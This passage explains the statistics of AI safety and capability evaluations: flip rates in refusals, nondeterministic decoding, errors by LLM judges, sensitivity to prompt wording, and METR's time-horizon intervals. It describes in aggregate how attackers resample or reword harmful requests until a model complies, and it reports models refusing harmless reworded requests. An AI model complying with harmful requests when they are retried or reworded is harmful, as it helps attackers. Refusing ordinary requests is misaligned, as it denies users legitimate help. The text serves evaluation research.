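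Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flipped" if its answers did not all get the same label.

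| Model | Flipped in 5 answers, temperature 0 | Flipped in 5 answers, temperature 1 | Flipped in all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The flip rate rises with the number of answers per request, because another answer can turn a consistent request into a flipped one but never the reverse. With 50 answers per request, the rates would have been higher. Larsen's 95% interval for Llama, 24.4% to 30.3%, accounts for drawing new requests but assumes the same 20 settings, so it does not cover the rate that more seeds would reveal.

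Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as full compliance gave a rate of 17.8%. Stability also varied by topic. A separate analysis of Llama sorted requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers under the same label, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Requests for copyrighted text are borderline harmful, so the overall flip rate is a poor guide to how consistently these models refuse to help with something like a weapon.

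Larsen also checked how well a single answer represents a request. For Llama, one answer matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, which suits an evaluator who wants to classify individual requests. A published failure rate depends less on which answers are drawn, because it is an average and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Llama fully complied in 5.9% of its answers. If an evaluator drew one answer at random for each of the 876 requests, the full-compliance rate would vary between draws with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Larsen warns that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions, but that risk therefore applies mainly to close comparisons and small tests.

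The four models are small and, by late 2026, old. Larsen ran them without a system prompt and notes that larger or closed models may behave differently. The study shows that a model can remain inconsistent on the same request after safety training, and that testing only one answer would miss this, but it can't be used to estimate a frontier model's flip rate. The average harm rate does set an upper limit, because the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer in five tries cannot exceed five times that rate. At the 0.47% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, the limit is 2.4%, far below the rates in the table. At 5.33%, the rate without a system prompt, the limit is 27%, so flip rates like those of the small models would be possible.

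### Why greedy decoding still varies

The same request often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token and should give the same answer every time. At this setting, Llama gave five identical responses for 73.4% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trace the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits each sum in a language model across many parallel units and can combine the parts in a different order from run to run.

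These rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 as the next word and "butter" has 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may diverge. In a safety test, the two words might be the first words of a refusal and of a helpful reply.

Other users' requests can have the same effect. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers because the server was busier the second time. Engineers can remove this variation with software settings that fix the order of the additions, but these slow the model down. Larsen ran the models in batches of 32 without such settings. An outside evaluator who tests a model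 through a developer's service usually can't control batching, and Joshi and colleagues add that a provider may replace the model behind a name without notice.

### How many answers per request

Averaging several answers to each request reduces only the decoding noise, so the gain soon levels off. Miller works this out for a test in which the success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average decoding variance is 1/6. With K answers per question, the variance of the score is

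variance with one answer × (1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four cuts it by half, and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, so the interval never shrinks below about 58% of its original width.

If a new request costs as much as a repeat, the evaluator gets a narrower interval by spending the whole budget on new requests with one answer each. Repeats make sense when good requests are scarce or expensive, or when the evaluator wants to know how consistent the model is. The margin of error then depends on how much the runs of each request agree. Anthropic tested whether its models would refuse malicious requests while working as coding agents, using 61 requests with ten runs each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%, but Anthropic reported no margins of error. If all 610 runs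 were independent, the 95% margin for Mythos 5.1 would be ±2.3 points. If all ten runs of a request always agreed, it would be ±7.4 points. The 6.7-point gap between the two models is well outside the noise in the first case. In the second, it is within the noise unless the analyst pairs the results by request.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove decoding noise, and gives an example with true-or-false questions that a model answers in one token. At temperature 1, the chance of a correct answer is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model is always right on questions where that chance exceeds one half and always wrong on the others. Every score becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. Repeating questions at temperature 1 could instead have brought the total variance down toward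 1/12. Even with one answer per question, temperature 0 doesn't reduce the total variance, which is also 1/4 at temperature 1 (1/12 between questions plus 1/6 from decoding noise).

Changing the temperature can also bias the score. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies, and the compliant token has a 10% probability on every request. The harm rate is then 10% at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0. Joshi and colleagues report that tests with deterministic decoding systematically underestimate rare dangerous outputs. But the bias can go the other way. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, possibly because the answers had become less coherent. Evaluators have to test at the temperature users get if they want to measure the failure rate in use.

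### One failure in many tries

An attacker who can resend a request needs only one harmful answer. The probability of getting one in k tries can be much higher than the average failure rate, and two models with the same average can differ widely. If a request draws a harmful answer with probability x on each independent try, the chance of at least one in k tries is

1 − (1 − x)^k

Three invented models each have an average failure rate of 2%. Model A fails 2% of the time on every request. Model B fails 40% of the time on one request in 20 and never on the others. Model C always fails on one request in 50 and never on the others. The table gives the share of requests that yield at least one harmful answer.

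| Model | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every request fails 2% of the time | 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| B: 5% of requests fail 40% of the time | 2% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| C: 2% of requests always fail | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With one answer per request, the three models get the same score and the same interval. Repeating each request shows how they differ. All of model A's variance is decoding noise, so repeats narrow its interval as much as new requests would. Repeats do not narrow model C's interval at all.

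An evaluator who collected n answers to a request and saw c failures can estimate the risk over k tries, for k up to n, by the chance that k answers picked from those n include a failure:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two failures in 20 answers, the estimated risk over five tries is 45%. Putting the observed 10% into the earlier formula gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The evaluator should then average the estimated risk over requests. Applying the formula to the overall failure rate instead would assume that every model is like model A, and would usually overstate the risk.

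Of 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For these, Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two tries, and that 69% would produce full compliance within five. The other 87% of combinations never produced full compliance, so their risk over many more tries is unknown. If a model fully complies with a request once in 1,000 tries on average, 20 answers have only a 2% chance of revealing this, but an attacker with 400 tries has a 33% chance of success.

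In one of its tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, Anthropic allows an automated attacker 400 calls. The attacker sees which attempts the safeguards blocked and can try another approach. The formula for independent tries doesn't cover an attacker that learns, so a failure rate from repeated identical requests can't predict how often such an attacker will succeed.

### When the judge is wrong

Every rate so far depends on a judge's labels. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the 35,005 usable answers from two of the four models, and compared its labels with those of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges agreed on 89.1% of answers. That sounds high, but both labelled most answers as refusals, so they would have agreed on 71.2% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

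κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

The two judges' labels had a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention this is "substantial" agreement, but the judges still differed widely on which answers were failures. The Llama judge labelled 5.6% of answers as full compliance, and Claude labelled 8.3%. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude labelled as full compliance, the Llama judge gave the same label to fewer than half and labelled 940 as refusals. The failure rate was therefore about half again as high with Claude as the judge, although the models, requests and answers were the same. Changing the judge also moved the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3% to 32%, and each of those estimates lies outside the other's 95% interval.

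A judge can label identical answers differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to each of 154 requests, and Claude assigned mixed labels to the answers for 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for 1 of 643 such requests. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge, which Larsen had run at its default temperature of 1.

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs, a standard formula corrects the average. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (its *sensitivity*), f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake (its *false-positive rate*), and q the share of all answers that it flags. The false-negative rate is 1 − s. If the true failure rate is θ, then q = θs + (1 − θ)f, and solving for θ gives

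θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 independent answers, of which 50 are harmful, so the true rate is 0.5%. A good judge flags 90% of harmful answers and only 1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 45 harmful answers and about 100 of the 9,950 harmless ones, or 145 in all, which gives a measured failure rate of 1.45%. That is almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flags are mistakes. The ordinary 95% interval is 1.45% ± 0.23 percentage points, which excludes the true rate. If the developer then halved the true rate to 0.25%, the measured rate would fall only to about 1.2%.

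The correction recovers the right average: (0.0145 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) is about 0.005, or 0.5%. But the evaluator has to estimate s and f by having people check some of the judge's labels, and the interval must include the error in those estimates. If people check m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

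With 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers checked, the 95% interval is 0.5% ± 0.74 percentage points, which extends below zero. Almost all of its width comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so another 10,000 answers from the model would barely narrow it.

When failures are rare, having people read every flagged answer takes less work. In the example, they would read 145 answers and confirm 45 failures, which removes the false positives. They would still need to sample the 9,855 unflagged answers for failures the judge missed. If they read 1,000 of those and found none, the rest could still plausibly contain up to about 30 failures, so the rate among the 10,000 answers could be anywhere from 0.45% to about 0.75%.

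An evaluator can't safely reuse s and f from an earlier model. On identical pairs of answers, Larsen's Claude judge gave contradictory verdicts 0.44% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of the time for Qwen 2.5. Instructions can also affect results. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested guardrail models, which check text against a written list of rules. Changing only the order of the rules lowered one model's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. In Messing's data, though, the wording of the instructions had little effect, so evaluators need to measure its effect for their own judge.

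The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic grades its single-turn tests strictly so that it can see more kinds of failure. Many of the Fable 5.1 responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A reader who finds those responses acceptable would consider them false positives, and the ±0.73 does not account for that disagreement.

Messing's method includes uncertainty from the choice of judge in the interval, so the interval widens when judges disagree. The method requires several judges and misses any error they all share. Only labels from outside the set of judges can reveal such an error.

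## Scores when the same request is reworded

When evaluators repeat a request, they keep its wording the same, so the interval around the failure rate describes only one *template*, meaning the instructions, labels and layout that surround every request in a test. A template that makes harmful answers five percentage points more likely on every request raises the average failure rate by five points but hardly changes the scatter between requests, which evaluators use to calculate the standard error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, treats reruns of one template as a test of repeatability only. It recommends that evaluators publish the exact template, the number of variants they tried and how they combined the results.

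### Early studies of prompt formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering of prompts, for example writing "PASSAGE" for "Passage", and aimed for formats that a user might plausibly choose. For each of 53 classification tasks they drew ten formats at random, and the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy. The largest gap they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

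Such gaps can reverse a comparison between models. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format. Both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 examples in 76% of those reversals. Two evaluators using different formats could have published opposite conclusions, each with a significance test that was valid for the format used.

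Running every question in every format is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, a method that runs a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. The simplest version uses this model:

log-odds of a correct answer = effect of the template − difficulty of the question

The method tests every template on some questions and every question in some templates, so an analyst can estimate both sets of numbers and fill in the missing scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, it estimated the scores of 100 templates from as many answers as two ordinary runs produce. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median of the resulting score distribution as typical performance, the 5th percentile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting would get, and the 95th as what an expert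 could achieve. Estimating percentiles near the ends required more data than estimating the median. For most of the 15 open models, the best and worst templates differed by about ten points within a subject, but the gap was small when scores were averaged over all subjects.

In 2026, Messing found that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. For agents, the *harness* (the system prompt, tools and control loop around a model) mattered more. Messing compared results for 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work in a command line. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included the variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

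### Harmful requests in five wordings

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, and *EvalSafetyGap* describes a similar effect on safety scores as a concern that still needed testing. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, using 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. They put each request into five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models received identical texts at temperature 0, and a Claude model judged whether each answer contained usable harmful content.

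| Model | Unsafe answers, original wording | Lowest and highest of the five forms | Requests unsafe in at least one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% to 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 25.1% |

No single form drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers. Answers to individual requests changed more than the averages did. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in another form. Other answers changed from unsafe to safe, which kept the average rates of unsafe answers from rising.

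Five attempts also give a model more chances to fail than one, so decoding noise could produce the same pattern. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and no request changed from safe to unsafe. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap, so part of its 27.8% may be noise. They also reworded 250 harmless requests, and the models refused 6% to 18% of them after answering the original versions.

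An average can therefore stay the same while many individual answers change. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) describes a test in which models decide what to protect first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two judges accepted 262 of the rewrites. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift. With one rewrite per prompt, changes in opposite directions would cancel in the average here too.

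The effect also varies by task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often open models, most of them older, refused harmless tasks. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time on a task about offensive language when the prompt did not insist on an answer, but the wording made almost no difference on a task about logical inference. Rewording still affects newer models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on a study of 14 frontier models, reports that agents often handled technical faults well but could fail when someone reworded an instruction.

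Rewording the judge's instructions can also change scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the judge's prompt while keeping the judge model, the 400 harmful requests and the six tested models the same. Measured harm rates moved by up to 24.2 points, and by up to 20.1 points when only the surface wording changed. In Messing's safety data, by contrast, the wording of the judge's prompt hardly mattered.

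### A clinical benchmark under six conditions

A prompt can also contain background material, and this can change the results more than rewording does. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models. They kept the task wording the same and varied the material in front of the question:

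- closed-book: nothing but the question and its options;
- clean evidence: a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the correct answer;
- conflict evidence: the same explanation plus one distracting sentence;
- standard retrieval: passages from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site;
- agentic retrieval: a report that a multi-step search system compiled from the same site;
- maximum context: as much retrieved text as the model could take in.

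A *high-risk error* is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. An *unsafe answer* is defined more strictly, as one that directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. The last column counts risky wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked repeatedly.

| Condition | Accuracy (95% interval) | High-risk errors | Unsafe answers | Confident risky errors |
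|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% (67.7 to 79.2) | 12.0% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% (90.7 to 97.0) | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% (88.8 to 95.7) | 3.5% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% (70.5 to 81.4) | 9.6% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% (72.6 to 83.3) | 10.3% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% (68.4 to 79.5) | 10.6% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

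Wind and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the 200 questions with replacement 1,000 times, keeping the conditions and models fixed. The printed limits are averages of the limits for each of the 34 models, so they describe a typical single model rather than the average of all 34.

The closed-book interval is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy would vary with other questions of the same kind. It can't be used to predict accuracy with clean evidence, which is 20.6 points higher.

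Most of the variation between conditions comes from the two that include a radiologist's explanation. Nobody would have that explanation in practice, so Wind and colleagues treat clean evidence as an upper limit. Average accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.4 points across all six conditions, but only 2.1 points across the four without the explanation. Wind and colleagues attribute 43% of the variance in accuracy to the condition and 9% to the model family, but the condition's share would be far smaller if the two conditions with the explanation were left out.

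Changes in accuracy did not always match changes in safety. Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval, but it also produced more high-risk errors and more confident errors. Adding one distracting sentence to the clean evidence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. The published comparison has no intervals for these safety rates, and some differences are tiny. Across the four conditions without the explanation, unsafe answers ranged from 1.6% to 2.0%, a difference of less than one question in 200 for the average model. The labels are also uncertain, because a second radiologist agreed with the first on whether choosing an answer option would be a high-risk error for only 59.8% of the options.

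### Treating wordings as a random draw

An analyst can include wording in the interval by treating the templates as a random sample from a larger population, as Miller does with questions. If every request appears in every template, the design is *crossed*, and each score is a sum of parts:

score = overall average + request effect + template effect + request-by-template effect + decoding noise

The request-by-template effect covers requests that fail in one template and not in another, as many did in Zhou and colleagues' data. With N requests, V templates and R answers to each combination, the variance of the average is

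σ²(request)/N + σ²(template)/V + σ²(request × template)/(NV) + σ²(decoding)/(NVR)

Messing's formula has the same core and adds terms for judges and temperatures. For right-or-wrong scores, the analyst can model the same effects with a generalized linear mixed model that has random effects for requests and templates. Only adding templates reduces the second term of the formula. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly notes that adding questions does not reduce differences caused by the choice of judge.

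Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rates in the five forms were 14.9%, 14.3%, 7.8%, 6.5% and 7.3%. An evaluator who used only the original wording would report 14.9% ± 3.6 points, while one who used only the mixture of English and Chinese would report 6.5% ± 2.5 points. These intervals do not overlap, although the model and the requests are the same.

The average over the five forms is 10.2%. If the analyst treats the forms as fixed and redraws only the requests, the margin is about ±2 points. If the analyst instead treats the forms as a random draw, the standard error comes from the standard deviation of the five rates, which is 4.1 points. The standard error is 4.1/√5, or 1.8 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small because the standard deviation is estimated from only five numbers. The t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78, so the margin is ±5.1 points and the interval runs from 5.1%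 to 15.2%. Adding a term for the sampling of requests, with the usual approximation for the multiplier, changes the margin by no more than about 0.2 points.

Even that margin is rough, because with five templates the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one, or from 2.4 to 11.7 points here. With 20 templates, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.5 times. Using fewer templates also raises the multiplier for the margin, to 4.3 with three and 12.7 with two. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of commonly used strategies and concludes that prompts contribute little of the variance. It reports Bayesian intervals, but with only three families these depend heavily on the prior.

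These calculations also assume a bell curve, but the five rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro cluster near 15% and 7%. Three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software, so they are not independent draws either. Zhou and colleagues state that their forms are not a sample from any defined population, and the ±5.1 points should not be read as a finding about Gemini.

An evaluator with a large pool of templates can more simply draw one at random for each request. Each score then reflects a random request and a random template, so Miller's ordinary standard error covers both sources of variation. The evaluator can't tell from these data how much of the variation comes from wording, but the confidence interval is valid for the average score over the pool.

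### Whose wordings?

Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool of prompts, which can matter more than any of the statistics. In Messing's MMLU analysis, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth variant, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because all variants should ask for the same answer format. Without that instruction, many responses were cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Excluding the variant is sensible for measuring what a model knows, but real users do leave out instructions, so an estimate of their experience should include such prompts.

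If the population is ordinary users, common wordings should count for more than rare ones. Suppose 90% of users write like the original requests in Zhou and colleagues' test, and the other four forms share the remaining 10% equally. The unsafe rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is then 14.3%, up from 10.2% when all five forms count equally. Real weights have to come from samples of actual use.

Many studies let a language model write the variants. In a study of deception by 16 models, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, had a language model rephrase each of 1,000 reasoning problems once, and gave the same rephrased set to every model. Because each problem has its own wording, an ordinary standard error across problems includes the variation this rephrasing produces. But it covers only the kinds of wording the paraphrasing model writes, which may not include the misspellings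 and half-finished sentences that people type. Filtering the prompts narrows the range further. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of harmless requests, each with five paraphrases. The researchers selected prompts that automated safety classifiers had given borderline scores. Models should be unusually inconsistent on such prompts, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users meet an inconsistent refusal.

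Rewording can also change the request itself. Zhou and colleagues' judge rated the indirect questions as keeping the harmful intent in only 82.4% of cases, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. Some of the apparent safety of responses to indirect questions therefore comes from milder requests.

### People who look for a failure

An attacker needs only one wording that works, so an average over wordings is the wrong measure, and the right one is closer to the share of requests for which at least one wording succeeds. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share was 27.8% over five forms, compared with 14.9% for the worst single form. PromptEval's percentiles miss this difference because they rank templates by their average over all questions, while an attacker can choose a different wording for each request.

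Zhou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.5 to 15.7 points for the gap between those two figures. They resampled the requests but kept the same five forms, so the interval applies only to those forms. Testing another wording can only raise the share of requests with at least one failure. Bootstrapping the wordings would not help, because a resample can't contain a wording worse than the worst one observed. The worst case in a test is therefore a lower bound on the worst case over all wordings, and ordinary sampling intervals don't account for how much higher that could be. Sclar and colleagues likewise describe the gaps they found with ten formats as lower bounds.

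A high percentile is easier to estimate than a maximum. If an evaluator draws five wordings at random, the chance that all five miss the worst 5% of the population is 0.95^5, or 77%. The evaluator needs 59 wordings to bring that chance below 5%. Like the formula for repeated tries, this calculation does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal. An evaluator can report the highest failure rate found, with the number of wordings and the search method, and label it a lower bound on the maximum. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers asked for worst-case outcomes to appear beside averages.

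## METR's time horizon and its confidence interval

The intervals in the previous sections describe scores and failure rates. METR, a nonprofit that prioritizes measurements that help people assess the risks of autonomous AI, publishes a 95% interval for a length of time. Its *time horizon* expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR reads the time horizon off a fitted curve, so the result depends on choices that don't arise with a simple average, such as the shape of the curve.

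### From task results to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no valid human times, and that METR used a value from an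 expert for these instead. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p(t) is the predicted chance of success. The two fitted parameters are h, the 50% time horizon, where p(t) is one half, and β, which determines how quickly p(t) falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. The same curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

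At a model's horizon, its success rate averages about 50% across tasks but varies widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of tasks rather than from decoding noise.

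### The bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap that has three levels. For each model, the software

1. draws task families with replacement,
2. draws tasks within each chosen family,
3. draws attempts within each chosen task,
4. fits the curve again and records h.

The interval covers the middle 95% of the recorded values. In every fit, METR weights each task by 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

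Drawing whole families first, like Miller's clustered standard errors, accounts for the tendency of results within a family to agree. Attempts at the same task agree even more. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The share would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and their outcomes depended only on the task's length. Redrawing only the attempts would therefore make the interval much too narrow.

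Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, discusses the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in a January 2026 note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. The model's estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper limit is about 11 times the lower one. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

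METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so the printed intervals don't reliably show whether one model is ahead of another. Kwa thinks the error bars for paired comparisons are only "a bit smaller", and he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Why the intervals widened

According to Kwa, intervals had historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction. For Opus 4.5, the factors were 2.7 downward and 4.2 upward. The suite was beginning to saturate, meaning that few of its tasks were still hard for the best models.

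A task provides the most information about the horizon when the model's chance of success is near one half. The information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.02 at p = 0.98. Consider an invented suite with ten independent tasks in each doubling of human time, from one minute to 34 hours, and one attempt at each. If β is 0.6, the standard large-sample approximation gives these 95% intervals:

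| True time horizon | Interval extends by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.1 each way |
| 12 hours | 3.0 each way |
| 24 hours | 3.9 each way |

The suite has plenty of tasks shorter and longer than a one-hour horizon but almost none longer than a 24-hour horizon, so an analyst can hardly tell how quickly the success rate falls on tasks beyond 24 hours. METR's real suite also has fewer long tasks than short ones, which makes its intervals widen faster as the horizon grows, especially upward.

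Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so more than half of that range is extrapolation. Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

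### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap keeps the human times and the shape of the curve fixed. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR by the statistician Alexander Barry, estimates how much such choices matter.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
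| Correction for noise in human times | Down by about 30% for frontier models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| Correction of a regularization mistake | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Opus 4.6: from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min; most others change by 5% to 10% |

The shape of the curve matters because the logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while models occasionally fail trivial ones. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model achieves 90%, the mismatch counts heavily in the fit and makes the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this made its performance strictly better, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to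 more than two hours.

Barry also tried about ten alternative methods and compared how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with one β shared by all models. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, about 30% below the published value. The published interval uses a separate β for each model, so it doesn't account for the effect of sharing β, although it happens to be wide enough to include the lower estimate.

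Similarly, until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly included a regularization penalty on steep curves, which made every fit slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. A bootstrap can't reveal such a mistake because every redraw repeats it.

METR had published 34 of the 228 tasks, and a model might have seen them in training. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 40% lower, mainly because of a handful of research-engineering tasks that were excluded. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the high scores legitimate. Some bootstrap draws leave out most of the research-engineering tasks in question, so the interval reflects how much the horizon depends on them.

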